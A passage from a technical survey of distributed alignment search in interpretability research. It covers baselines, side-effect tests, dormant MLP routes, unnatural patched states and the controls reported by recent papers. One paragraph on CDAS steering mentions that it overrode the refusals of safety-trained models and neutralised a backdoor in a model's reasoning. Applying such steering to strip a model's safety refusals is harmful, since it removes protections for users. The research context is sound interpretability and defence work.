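This rules out one plausible confound at the last state, but not features that always accompany the plural, which no choice of nouns can separate from number. For sites inside the network, Tanyel and Ayvaz argue that later layers receive only the net effect, so whatever DAS isolates there contributes little to the answer. Their argument is a good reason not to call such a site important for the output, but it does not settle whether two features cancel there. Makelov and colleagues considered this possibility for their own example and thought it unlikely, because cancelling pairs would have to exist in a great many layers.

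A full-state swap is an unsuitable reference when it is supposed to fail. In all the tasks that Tanyel and Ayvaz tested, the counterfactual label is the source's own answer. Many DAS experiments instead copy one variable from the source and keep another from the base. Some RAVEL pairs, for example, require a swap to change a city's continent but not its language. According to Tanyel and Ayvaz, MIB reports that the full-state swap fails completely on these pairs, so a higher DAS score there would not indicate an excess.

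Hierarchical equality has the same problem, but only when the right equality differs between base and source. With the base (A, A, B, B) and the source (D, E, F, F), the last two items are equal in both inputs, so the label is false whether the swap copies the left equality or the whole state. The full copy is a fair reference for base-source pairs like this one. A researcher could apply the check to those pairs and use the others to test whether the subspace leaves the right equality unchanged.

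## Checking for side effects and unnatural states

A swap can produce the predicted answer but also change facts that should stay the same. Researchers test for these side effects by asking the network other questions after the swap. A swap can also work through a part of the network that is inactive on ordinary inputs. To detect this, researchers trace the effect through the weights and compare the network's state after the swap with the states that real inputs produce.

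### Changing the country and keeping the language

RAVEL, the benchmark of factual knowledge, tests for side effects with several questions about the same entity. Suppose DAS has found a subspace for a city's country. The researcher runs the model on the source sentence "Tokyo is a large city" and copies the values in that subspace into three base prompts about Paris.

| Base prompt | Normal answer | Answer after an ideal swap |
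|---|---|---|
| Paris is in the country of | France | Japan |
| People in Paris speak | French | French |
| Paris is in the continent of | Europe | Europe |

The source sentence asks no question, so the swap cannot succeed by copying a finished answer. If it worked perfectly, copying the whole state at the city's name would change all three answers, but only one of them should change.

Huang and colleagues calculate two scores for each attribute and average them:

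Cause = share of questions about the target attribute where the answer becomes the source's value

Iso = share of questions about other attributes where the answer stays the same

Disentangle = (Cause + Iso) / 2

A swap that does nothing has a Cause score near 0 and an Iso score near 1, so its Disentangle score, the average of the two, is about 50%. A perfect copy of the whole city has the opposite scores and the same average. A Disentangle score near 50% is therefore no evidence that a method has separated anything.

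Standard DAS trains only on questions about the target attribute. If its subspace for the country also carries the language, the loss does not rise. Huang and colleagues therefore introduced a multi-task version (MDAS), which adds a second term:

loss = cross-entropy on the target question + average cross-entropy on the other questions

For the other questions, the correct label is the base city's own value, so the search now has a reason to leave "French" alone.

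### Results on RAVEL

Huang and colleagues compared the methods on Llama2-7B. They changed the residual stream, the running state to which each layer adds its output, at the last token of the entity's name. The first two columns of scores cover all five entity types, and the last two cover only cities that were not in the training data.

| Method | Disentangle, new entities | Disentangle, new prompts | Cause, cities | Iso, cities |
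|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the whole state | 40.5 | 39.5 | – | – |
| Principal components | 39.5 | 39.1 | 42.2 | 35.2 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 48.6 | 46.8 | 23.7 | 81.9 |
| Adversarial probe | 48.8 | 50.9 | 46.2 | 51.6 |
| Mask over units | 52.2 | 49.8 | 61.0 | 52.6 |
| Multi-task mask | 53.7 | 53.9 | 59.9 | 63.8 |
| DAS | 56.5 | 57.3 | 73.0 | 51.3 |
| MDAS | 60.1 | 65.6 | 57.1 | 89.8 |

A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rebuild a state from a few active features, chosen here from 16,384. The adversarial probe looks for a subspace whose removal makes the attribute hard to predict. The masks select whole units without rotating the state.

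MDAS has the best average, but it changes the target less often than DAS. For the country of a city, DAS makes the right change in 83.8% of cases but leaves other attributes intact in only 30.1%, compared with 65.6% and 82.7% for MDAS. A paper that reported only IIA on the country question would rank DAS above MDAS, even though MDAS is better at isolating the country.

For every method, using more dimensions generally raises the Cause score and lowers the Iso score, so a rank sweep is more informative if it plots both.

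The average can also hide opposite failures. On new verbs, DAS has a Disentangle score of 51.8%. Its subspace for the past tense changes the past tense in 92.0% of cases but preserves the other attributes in only 11.9%, while its subspace for a verb's definition has a Cause score of 12.0% and an Iso score of 90.3%. For the past tense, MDAS has a Cause score of only 1.2%. Almost every verb has its own past tense, so a subspace that transfers this form to new verbs may have to encode which verb it is. The penalty for side effects would then leave MDAS with little it could swap.

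When MDAS changed a city's country, it often changed the language too, and when it changed the latitude, it often changed the longitude. The other four supervised methods had trouble with the same pairs. MDAS could, however, separate language from continent. If the model works out the language from the country at a later step, changing the country ought to change the language, and a low Iso score would then accurately reflect the model. The answer format can also link two attributes. Intervening on the continent subspace that DAS found also changed the time zone 62% of the time, but many time zones in the data have names that begin with the continent, such as "Europe/Moscow".

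Once the search trains on Iso, that score is no longer an independent check. A researcher could leave one attribute, such as the time zone, out of the MDAS loss and test whether the swap still preserves it.

### Why a full copy fails in MIB

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, include three of RAVEL's city attributes (country, continent and language) in a broader comparison. Their causal-variable track scores a method by IIA on pairs that target one variable. They keep only examples that the model answers correctly without a swap.

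For each attribute, half of the base prompts ask about it and half ask about another one. Swapping the country, for example, should change the answers in the first half and leave those in the second half the same. Copying the whole state at the city's name changes the answers in both halves, so it can be right only about half of the time. At the last token of the prompt, a full copy can replace the base prompt's question as well as its city, because the source is either a question about a different attribute or a sentence from Wikipedia.

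The multiple-choice task separates two variables in a similar way. A model may first find the position of the correct option and then look up its letter. Suppose the correct option is fourth in the base prompt and second in the source prompt, and the two prompts use different letters. Replacing the base's position with the source's should make the model answer with the letter of the base prompt's second option. If the swap copies the answer letter instead, the model gives the source prompt's letter, which counts as a miss.

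The table shows the results for Llama-3.1 8B. Each cell has the average IIA over all layers, with the best layer in brackets.

| Method | Continent | Country | Language | Option position | Carry in addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 75 (83) | 58 (64) | 63 (70) | 77 (91) | 54 (65) |
| Mask over units | 68 (80) | 53 (59) | 58 (64) | 66 (73) | 47 (58) |
| Mask over principal components | 62 (74) | 48 (54) | 53 (57) | 53 (74) | 37 (56) |
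| Mask over autoencoder features | 64 (72) | 50 (57) | 55 (57) | 58 (65) | 38 (55) |
| Copy of the whole state | 53 (62) | 47 (53) | 47 (57) | 46 (68) | 35 (45) |

DAS scores highest in every column. Sparse autoencoder features score no better than the model's own units, even though a mask trained on the same task selects the features. Mueller and colleagues find DAS's lead unsurprising because it is the only method compared that learns its directions from the high-level causal model. They treat its scores as a target for methods that learn without labels from that model.

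The scores for country and language are modest, given that doing nothing already scores about 50%. DAS also scores lower than a mask over units on the carry in Gemma-2, where the mask reaches 43% at its best layer and DAS reaches 35%. Mueller and colleagues consider the Gemma results chance-level. They suggest that the models may have no such variable, or may store it in a form that no linear subspace captures.

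When the target is the answer letter, a full copy reaches 100% in the best layer of both Llama-3.1 and Gemma-2. A smaller subspace shows an advantage only on pairs that require part of the base to be preserved. These pairs also make it harder to raise the score by pushing the output further towards the source, because on half of them the answer should not change. But they do not test how the swap changes the output. A swap could leave every other attribute intact while using a route that the network never uses on ordinary inputs.

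### One part ignored, one part never moved

The three-unit network from the first section, with hidden state (x, 0, x) and output weights (0, 2, 1), shows how this happens. Makelov and colleagues call the first unit causally disconnected because it doesn't affect the output, and the second dormant because it is 0 for every input.

Take a direction that mixes these two units, (cos α, sin α, 0), and swap along it with base b and source s. The two states differ by (s − b, 0, s − b), and the component of this difference along the direction is (s − b) cos α. The swap adds that amount times the direction, so the second unit rises from 0 to (s − b) cos α sin α. It has an output weight of 2, which gives

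output = b + (s − b) sin 2α

For b = 1 and s = 3, the results are:

| α | Direction | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | First unit only | 1 |
| 15° | Mostly the first unit | 2 |
| 45° | Equal parts | 3 |
| 90° | Second unit only | 1 |

Neither unit can transfer the value by itself. Swapping the first changes a number that doesn't affect the output, and swapping the second replaces a zero with a zero. Swapping along a mixture of the two works because it takes the difference in the first unit and adds part of it to the second. Makelov and colleagues prove more generally that, with one part of each kind, an equal mixture has the largest effect.

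### An MLP direction in GPT-2

Such mixtures can arise in many places in a language model. Each layer of GPT-2 small contains a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which expands a token's 768 numbers to 3,072 and then multiplies them by an output matrix that reduces them to 768 again. Changes along at least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions therefore don't affect the matrix's output, even though the hidden state varies along those dimensions when the input changes.

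Makelov and colleagues studied the IOI task. Earlier work on GPT-2 small had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write information about name order into the residual stream at the last token, and that heads in layers 9 to 11 read it there. The layer 8 MLP lies between these two groups of heads, but its output contributes little because the information can bypass it through the residual stream.

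They trained DAS to find one direction for name order inside this MLP and another in the residual stream after layer 8. They tested both with new names, objects, places and a new sentence template, so memorised training sentences cannot explain the results. The main measure is

reduction = 1 − (logit difference after the swap) / (logit difference before)

where the logit difference is the model's preference for the right name over the other name in the sentence. At 100%, the preference is gone, and above 100% it has reversed on average. The last column shows how often the model then answered with the other name.

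| What the swap copies | Reduction | Other name given |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP state | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its part that the output matrix uses | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Its part that the output matrix ignores | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its part that the later heads use | 127.5% | 63.1% |
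| Its part that the later heads ignore | 13.9% | 0.4% |

Copying the entire MLP state makes the model slightly more confident in the right name, but copying just one direction of it removes almost half of the model's preference for that name. Most of that effect disappears without the part of the direction that the output matrix ignores. The direction's two parts have lengths of 0.65 and 0.75, close to the equal mixture in the small example. The MLP's output depends only weakly on name order before the swap, but strongly and with the opposite sign afterward.

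Makelov and colleagues also gave an MLP random weights, trained DAS on its hidden state, and added the resulting change in its output to the output of the real MLP. The direction found this way reduced the logit difference even more than the original one. The random MLP had learned nothing, so such a direction can exist merely because the MLP receives the name order in its input and can write to the residual stream that later heads read.

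The same pattern appeared with facts. Swapping the value along one direction in an MLP of GPT2-XL could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Removing the part of the direction that the model ignores eliminated the effect, and copying the whole MLP state did almost nothing.

### Diagnostics for a dormant route

Makelov and colleagues use or recommend the following checks:

1. Split the direction into a part that the next weights ignore and a part that they use, then swap along the second part alone. A large drop suggests a dormant route.
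2. Compare how strongly real inputs differ along each part. In the MLP, the ignored part separated the two name orders much better than the part with an effect.
3. Copy the whole component, the comparison that Tanyel and Ayvaz later made their reference.
4. Find out what normally writes to the direction. Only the attention heads already known to carry name order wrote it to the direction in the residual stream.
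5. Compare the direction with what later components read. The residual-stream direction had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction to which the later heads' attention was most sensitive. For random directions it would be about 0.03.
6. Search in the residual stream where possible. Everything earlier layers contribute at a token passes through it, so no signal at that token can go around the swap.

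The first check needs an adjustment for larger subspaces. Makelov and colleagues trained a 100-dimensional subspace in the MLP, and swapping it reduced the logit difference by 62%. They then split each of the 100 directions into its ignored and effective parts and swapped the 200-dimensional space spanned by these parts. The reduction was only 17%, because the larger swap no longer tied a change along an ignored direction to a change along an effective one. In the residual stream, the same procedure left the effect at about 200%.

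The split is exact for an MLP because a single matrix maps the hidden state to the output. In the residual stream, Makelov and colleagues found no direction that all later components ignore. They used the three most important heads for the task as a proxy for those components, so the last two rows of the table depend on the earlier account of which heads matter.

### The reply from the developers of DAS

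*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) gives the calculation behind the objection mentioned in the first section. It applies the first check to the small network's third unit, which carries the signal. The output weights are (0, 2, 1), so the direction (0, 0, 1) splits into an ignored part (0, −0.4, 0.8) and a used part (0, 0.4, 0.2). With base 1 and source 5, swapping the third unit changes the output from 1 to 5, but swapping along the used part changes it only to 1.8. The second swap has 20% of the first swap's effect, so the check wrongly rejects the third unit.

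The result depends on whether the used part is rescaled to length 1. Wu and colleagues leave its length below 1, but Makelov and colleagues define a swap along the subspace that the part spans, which requires rescaling it. In a footnote, Wu and colleagues expect rescaling to make the loss of effect larger, but here it does the opposite. The rescaled part is (0, 2, 1)/√5, the swapped state is (1, 1.6, 1.8), and the output is 5.

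| Direction | Effect kept, used part at its own length | Effect kept, used part rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| Third unit | 20% | 100% |
| First and second unit equally | 40% | 100% |

The misleading direction does better than the good one without rescaling. With rescaling, both pass, because this network has only one output and the used part always points along its weights. So neither version of the check can distinguish the good direction from the misleading one in this small network.

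GPT-2's MLP has 768 outputs, so the rescaled check can fail there, and it did. Wu and colleagues object more generally that natural states also vary along directions the output matrix ignores, so a faithful direction will usually have an ignored part. This is true, but in one important case the ignored part does not affect the rescaled check. If a direction points exactly along the difference between the base and source states, its used part contains everything in that difference that the output matrix passes on, so the effect stays the same.

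Wu and colleagues also object that the effect in IOI is too small. The MLP direction made the model give the other name in at most 4.2% of cases, although GPT-2 solves 91.6% of the questions. They regard this as a failure to find any structure. Makelov and colleagues argue that several heads normally carry this signal together, so shifting half of the preference from one place is a large effect, even if the top answer rarely changes. The objection applies less to the experiments with facts, where the swaps did change the answer.

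Both groups accept that swaps can have effects of this kind. Wu and colleagues regard them as discoveries about distributed representations, and say that two different descriptions of the small network's computation are correct. Makelov and colleagues partly agree, since rotating the hidden layer turns the misleading direction into the unit that carries the signal and makes one of the other two axes disconnected and the other dormant. Their distinction therefore relies on treating some parts of a network, such as an MLP, as real boundaries.

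This disagreement matters for the claim that the network uses a subspace on ordinary inputs, but hardly matters for the claim that the subspace can control the output. For GPT-2's MLP, the experiment with random weights favours Makelov and colleagues, because a search that succeeds equally well in an untrained component gives no evidence that the trained one has learned the variable.

### States that no input produces

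A swap combines numbers from two runs into a state that no single input may ever produce. Grant and colleagues call such a state divergent. In their simplest example, the natural states fill a circle of radius r. If the source is (r, 0), the base is (0, r) and the swap copies the first coordinate, the result is (r, r), which is outside the circle because it lies r√2 from the centre. They prove that among convex shapes, only a box aligned with the swapped axes avoids divergent states.

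To measure divergence in real models, they compare patched states with natural states from inputs that already have the values the swap is meant to produce. Their main measure is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance the points of one set must move to turn it into the other. The baseline is the distance between two sets of natural states. They also measure how far a patched state lies from a plane fitted to its natural neighbours, how well a weighted average of those neighbours can reconstruct it, and how dense the natural states are around it.

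All three methods tested produced patched states that were further from the natural ones than the baseline was. The methods were Boundless DAS on the price task, adding the difference between class averages, and rebuilding states with a sparse autoencoder. Divergence by itself is therefore too common to discredit a result.

Whether an unnatural state is a problem depends on where it diverges from the states the network normally produces and on what the researcher claims. In the three-unit network, intervening on any of four directions changes the output from 1 to 3 when the base input is 1 and the source input is 3. An input of 3 naturally produces the state (3, 0, 3).

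| Swapped direction | State after the swap | Squared distance from (3, 0, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| First and third unit equally | (3, 0, 3) | 0 |
| Third unit | (1, 0, 3) | 4 |
| First and second unit equally | (2, 1, 1) | 6 |
| Output weights (0, 2, 1) | (1, 0.8, 1.4) | 7.2 |

After a swap of the third unit, only the first unit has the wrong value, and the output doesn't depend on it. Grant and colleagues would call this divergence harmless for a claim about the output. The last two swaps make the second unit nonzero, though it is zero on every real input, and this changes the output. These swaps activate what Grant and colleagues call a hidden pathway, which undermines a claim about how the network normally computes its output.

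Divergence is also harmless when later layers use only the sign of a number. A swap can then combine a 5 with other values that normally accompany a 2. This combination never occurs naturally, but it changes nothing downstream because 5 and 2 are both positive.

A hidden pathway may also have no visible effect until the context changes. Grant and colleagues construct a small classifier in which adding the difference between class averages turns class B into class A, as intended, but does so through a unit that is inactive on all natural inputs. When a separate context value rises above 0.75, the same intervention produces class C, although natural inputs produce C only when that value is at least 1. A test set without such contexts would miss the fault. Grant and colleagues recommend reporting any divergence that affects later layers and testing interventions in varied contexts.

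One practical check is to find the natural states nearest to the patched state that have the intended values, fit a low-dimensional plane to them, and project the patched state onto that plane. If the output stays the same, the patched state's divergence from natural states was probably harmless. The check is approximate and can miss faults that appear in other contexts.

### Training the swap to stay natural

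The search can also take divergence into account from the start. Grant and colleagues add a term called the counterfactual latent loss, which compares the patched state ĥ with a target h_CL. The target is the average of natural states from inputs that have all the variable values expected after the swap:

loss = DAS loss + ε × (½ ‖ĥ − h_CL‖² − ½ cos(ĥ, h_CL))

The number ε sets the weight of the new term. In the three-unit network, the distance part of this term would favour the direction that mixes the first and third units. It would also penalise a swap of the third unit, because the term does not distinguish harmless from harmful divergence.

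On the price task, small values of ε reduced the earth mover's distance without lowering IIA. The task uses continuous amounts, so the original data contained few inputs with exactly the right values, and Grant and colleagues had to generate more. A researcher can use this loss only if such inputs exist and the high-level causal model labels them correctly.

A test on a synthetic network with ten classes replaced the DAS loss with a modified loss that compares the states only within the subspaces assigned to variables.

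| Training loss | Earth mover's distance | IIA |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 0.032 | 0.997 |
| Modified counterfactual latent loss | 0.007 | 0.999 |

The two alignments had almost the same IIA. They differed more when Grant and colleagues trained an alignment on one group of classes and tested it on another group with different spacing, where the new loss did better. Alignments that diverged more in training were less accurate on the new group, and divergence accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy. This is evidence that divergence can matter in practice, but it comes only from a small artificial task. Grant and colleagues also caution that hidden pathways may remain even when the distance is reduced.

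Concept DAS (CDAS) constrains the model's output instead of its hidden state. *Faithful Bi-Directional Model Steering via Distribution Matching and Distributed Interchange Interventions* (Bao et al., 2026) introduced it for steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by intervening on its internal states. Many steering methods train an intervention to make a desired answer as probable as possible, which can lead to overfitting and unnatural text. CDAS keeps the DAS swap but trains it to match the model's output probabilities for a counterfactual input. If the model gives an answer a probability of 70% on that input, pushing it to 99% increases the loss, as does changing the probabilities of unrelated words.

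The swap also sets the intervention's strength from the data and works in both directions, so CDAS needs less tuning. On AxBench, a large steering benchmark, CDAS did not always beat methods trained on preferences between outputs, though it may gain more from larger models. In two case studies, CDAS overrode the refusals of safety-trained models and neutralised a backdoor in a model's written reasoning, while maintaining general performance.

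However, matching the distribution does not determine which pathway produces the output. The misleading swap in the three-unit network would still meet an objective based only on outputs.

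## Which controls papers of 2025 and 2026 report

Researchers who use DAS can choose from many controls, but most papers report only a few. The sample here is 15 papers from January 2025 to November 2026 that use DAS or a close variant to support a claim about a network. They come from the top results of 11 arXiv searches. Some searches included the names of particular controls, so the sample probably makes controls look more common than they are.

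### The sample

Three of the papers study grammar. *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions* (2025) looks for mechanisms that language models use for more than one construction, such as questions and relative clauses. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) compares such mechanisms across languages, including German and Dutch. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) mainly uses activation patching, which copies activations without training a subspace, and checks the results with DAS.

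Another group of papers is about numbers. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) searches for number variables in small recurrent networks and transformers. According to *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B uses ordinary base-10 addition to answer questions about months, weekdays and hours. In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) ask whether a model represents the result of a sum the same way when it reads the sum as text and as an image.

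Four papers concern meaning or knowledge:

- *The Geometry of Metaphor* (2026) looks for a subspace that separates metaphorical from literal language.
- *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) studies how models keep using the right pronoun for a person.
- *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) proposes a shared mechanism that selects which context in a text, such as a belief or a hypothetical situation, a model reads a value from.
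- *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) examines how models represent whether a statement is correct.

*How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) and *Polarity Composition Hypothesis* (Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2026) are about negation. Earlier sections describe the other three papers.

The table uses "not reported" only for *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, *Bucketing the Good Apples* and Doan and colleagues. A dash means "not checked", so the paper may still report the control. The last column combines three controls because their entries would be identical.

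| Paper | Held-out split | Rank | Seeds and intervals | Control or rival variable | Whole-state patching | Isolation test | Untrained network, control task, unnatural states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* | New interventions | Several, best kept | – | – | – | – | – |
| *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* | Not reported | 64–256, some 4–32 | Not reported | Rival variables | Not reported | Built into the labels | Not reported |
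| *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions* | New construction | 1 | – | – | – | – | – |
| *The Confidence Manifold* | Five-fold, by group | 1–32 | – | – | – | – | – |
| *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* | Leave one out | 1 | – | – | Compared with DAS | – | – |
| *Bucketing the Good Apples* | For one of two DAS tasks | 1; 32–2,048 | Not reported | Not reported | On another task | Other attributes | Not reported |
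| *Arithmetic in the Wild* | Random pairs | 8 | – | – | – | – | – |
| *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* | – | Learned | – | – | – | – | – |
| *One mechanism for many mental spaces* | Other types of context | – | – | – | – | Double dissociation | – |
| *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* | New sentence pairs | 1 | – | – | – | – | – |
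| *The Geometry of Metaphor* | New examples | 16, 32 | 95% intervals | – | To choose the token | – | – |
| *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* | New prompt pairs | – | – | – | Compared with DAS | – | – |
| Juan and colleagues | New sums | Several up to 32 | Three seeds, mean | – | To choose the site | Current digit | – |
| *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* | New problems | Learned | Three seeds compared | – | – | Built into the labels | – |
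| Doan and colleagues | New events | 16–512 | Three seeds, mean | Rival variables | Not reported | Irrelevant events | Not reported |
| **Papers with an entry** | **13** | **9 varied or learned** | **4** | **2** | **5** | **6** | **0** |

The counts are minimums because of the dashes. Even so, nearly every paper has held-out data, while none of the three papers with complete entries in the last column reports any of that column's three controls.

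Entries in the same column can also differ greatly in strength. *Arithmetic in the Wild* draws 4,096 random pairs of prompts per task and sets 512 aside, so the same prompt can appear in both training and test pairs. Leaving out a whole construction, as two of the grammar papers do, is a much stricter test. For its rank entries, *The Confidence Manifold* applies DAS to stored states and counts a swap as successful if a classifier changes its prediction. The language model never continues its computation from the swapped state, so this sweep measures how many dimensions the classifier needs, not how many the network uses.

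Only two papers compare the effect of a learned subspace with whole-state patching. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* also swaps everything outside the learned subspace, which directly tests whether the rest of the state counteracts the subspace's effect on the output.

At least four of the papers use a more common baseline, a random subspace of the same rank. Juan and colleagues choose theirs from the principal components of the states, the directions along which the states vary most. This baseline is harder to beat than a subspace chosen from all directions, because the states hardly differ between inputs along many of those.

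### Negation in two language models

Doan and colleagues report the most controls of the three papers with complete entries. They gave two language models, Qwen3-8B and Phi-4 Mini Instruct, three assumptions and a claim. For example, an assumption might be "John did not visit PlaceA" and the claim "John visited PlaceA". The model had to answer T if the assumptions imply the claim, F if they contradict it, or U if they do neither.

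Their high-level causal model computes

r = m × p_a × p_c

Here p_a is the polarity of the assumption and p_c is the polarity of the claim, each +1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one. Their product, p_a × p_c, is the relative polarity. The variable m is 1 if the two sentences describe the same event and 0 otherwise. The answer is T for r = 1, F for r = −1 and U for r = 0. Doan and colleagues claim that both models contain subspaces for event matching and relative polarity, and that the two interact to produce the answer.

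A search for one of these variables could easily find another. Suppose the base is the example about John, whose answer is F, and the source also contains a matching assumption. The table shows the predicted answer after copying each variable.

| Source sentences | Source's own answer | Copy claim polarity | Copy assumption polarity | Copy relative polarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both negated | T | T | F | T |
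| Only the claim negated | F | T | T | F |
| Both affirmative | T | F | T | T |

If a researcher used only sources of the first kind, a subspace for relative polarity would look like one for claim polarity. The full mixture of training pairs for claim polarity would also be a weak test, because a perfect subspace for relative polarity would get 80% of them right. Of those pairs, 60% are of the first kind and another 20% require the answer to stay U. Doan and colleagues therefore score each kind of pair separately and report the lowest score. They call this confirmatory IIA, and it would be 0% for the relative polarity subspace.

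| Variable | Qwen3-8B, end of claim | Qwen3-8B, answer token | Phi-4 Mini, end of claim | Phi-4 Mini, answer token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim polarity | 88.1 | 13.3 | 77.0 | 52.4 |
| Assumption polarity | 70.2 | 15.3 | 68.3 | 41.7 |
| Relative polarity | 99.9 | 99.3 | 99.8 | 99.4 |
| Event matching | 90.7 | 62.9 | 88.4 | 68.9 |

The baseline for the two raw polarities is 50%, because their controls require T and F equally often and a swap that always produced T would be right half the time. A score of 68.3% is therefore only about a third of the way from the baseline to a perfect score. A further test makes it unlikely that swaps at the end of the claim always produce the same answer. Copying the same polarity from a different event left accuracy at 88% to 98%, and copying the opposite polarity produced the predicted new answer in 77% to 95% of cases.

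The experiment also shows why disrupting a subspace cannot identify what it contains. Doan and colleagues replaced the values in each learned subspace with values from randomly chosen examples. For claim polarity at Qwen's answer token, this lowered accuracy by 37.5 percentage points more than doing the same to a random subspace of equal rank. The model clearly depended on the learned subspace, but the subspace's IIA was 13.3%, so it did not behave like claim polarity.

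Relative polarity has the highest scores, but its controls don't rule out the most plausible alternative, that the subspace stores the finished choice between T and F. Such a subspace would pass too, as Doan and colleagues acknowledge, because copying relative polarity gives the source's own answer in every row of the table of predictions. Whole-state patching might also score close to 100% on these pairs, since the swap doesn't have to preserve anything from the base that would change the label.

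Another limit appeared when the source contained no matching event. Copying a relative polarity equal to the base's should leave the answer unchanged, but it did so in only 0.1% to 13.5% of cases. Copying the opposite value reversed the answer in more than 99% of cases, as predicted. Copying the subspace thus reversed the answer almost regardless of the value it was supposed to carry. The training data may have encouraged this, because every training pair with a matching event in the base but not in the source required a reversal. Testing only pairs with opposite values would have made the transfer look nearly perfect.

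The two subspaces interact. In one test, the base input had no matching event, so its answer was U. Opening the gate with one source and copying relative polarity from another produced the intended T or F in 63% to 98% of cases. Either swap alone did so in at most 12.5% of cases. The source for relative polarity also had the answer U, so copying its answer cannot explain the result.

The held-out split keeps all prompts about an event on the same side of the split. The events combine 50 names, 10 common verbs and three places or objects per verb, and the experiment uses 1,000 of the 1,500 possible combinations for the polarity variables, so most test events are new combinations of familiar words. Tests of the trained subspaces on other forms of negation give stronger evidence against memorisation. The relative polarity subspace transferred from "did not" to forms such as "never" and "failed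 to" with an IIA of at least 98.3%. On natural sentences from MNLI, a large inference data set, swaps at the answer token preserved or reversed the preference between T and F as intended in 84% to 95% of cases.

The rank sweep is informative because some of the pairs test whether the swap leaves the answer unchanged. Between ranks 16 and 512, the best score changed by at most 2.2 percentage points for relative polarity but by up to 22.6 points for the raw polarities, where the largest subspaces generally did worst. Larger swaps probably copied other variables along with the intended one, and this would not have been detected if the only measure of success were producing the source's answer.

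### Addition and logic in GPT-2 small

*Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* reports far fewer controls. Its central claim is that a network can use different intermediate variables for different inputs, so a combination of algorithms describes it better than any single one. The evidence comes from GPT-2 models fine-tuned to add three numbers and to evaluate logical expressions.

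The addition task has 1,000 possible inputs. The researchers trained each alignment on 256,000 pairs and evaluated it on all 999,000 ordered pairs of different inputs. At least 74% of the evaluation pairs were therefore new. However, each input would have appeared about 500 times in training, so the evaluation cannot rule out that the alignment relied on memorised values of single inputs.

Memorisation is a more serious possibility for the logic task. It has only 64 inputs, which form 4,096 ordered pairs if an input can be paired with itself. The training set is the same size, so if the researchers drew its pairs at random with replacement, it would contain about 63% of all possible pairs. The site covers 15 tokens with 768 numbers each, so a subspace of rank 256 has about 2.9 million free parameters, or about 700 for every training pair. Testing on expressions kept out of training would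 have checked for memorisation directly.

The logic scores also have a high baseline, since an intervention that does nothing scores 75%. When the truth value of X is copied from a random source, X changes in half of the pairs. A changed X alters the correct answer in only half of those. In "X and Y", for example, X makes no difference when Y is false. The correct answer therefore changes in only a quarter of all pairs.

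The same calculation gives a floor of 0.75 for 10 of the 13 variables in the logic experiment and 0.50 for the other three. The lowest threshold in the paper, an IIA of 0.80, is only a fifth of the way from 0.75 to a perfect score, which helps to explain why every candidate variable covered all inputs at that threshold. The results at a threshold of 1 are more informative, although memorisation could have raised them too.

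The intermediate scores for addition are easier to interpret. When one of the three numbers is copied from one input to the other, it matches the number it replaces in only one pair out of ten, so an intervention that changes nothing scores about 10%. An alignment that produces the right sum in most cases must therefore have changed the output as predicted, even if it learned to do so from the same 1,000 inputs.

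### Explaining a score of 0.78

*Bucketing the Good Apples* checks which inputs an imperfect alignment explains. In one experiment, GPT-2 small was fine-tuned to compute "(A and B) or C", where A, B and C are comparisons between tokens. At an early site, a rank-1 search for the final answer reached an IIA of about 0.78.

A subspace that contains only C would produce nearly the same score. A, B and C are each true half of the time. If C is true in the source, the copied value makes the answer true, as the high-level causal model predicts. If C is false in the source, the base's value of "A and B" determines the output, while the prediction depends on the source's value. These two agree in 62.5% of independent pairs. The expected score is therefore

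0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.625 = 0.81

With no intervention, the score would be 0.53. A researcher who compared 0.78 only with that baseline could conclude that the site partly represents the answer, although C alone explains the score.

Sorting the inputs pointed to this explanation. In the main group, "A and B" was always false, so C alone determined the answer. The remaining group also had a high IIA, but "A and B" was always true there. That made every answer true, so an intervention that does nothing would also score 100%.

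The same problem affects the paper's experiment with RAVEL. A multi-task search for the language spoken in a city reached an IIA of only 14.3% on held-out data from Llama-3.1-8B. After sorting, English-speaking and Spanish-speaking cities formed groups with an IIA of about 98%. But swapping the language between two English-speaking cities should still give the answer "English", so the high score within that group is not evidence that the subspace carries the language. The researchers conclude that the subspace does not represent language in general.

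For the logic task, they also conclude that the network computes "(A and B) or C" rather than the equivalent "(A or C) and (B or C)". They report searches for A, B, C and "A and B", and the results fit the first formula. They report no search for "A or C", which would have tested the second formula directly, so the network might also contain that formula's variables.

### Why some controls are rare

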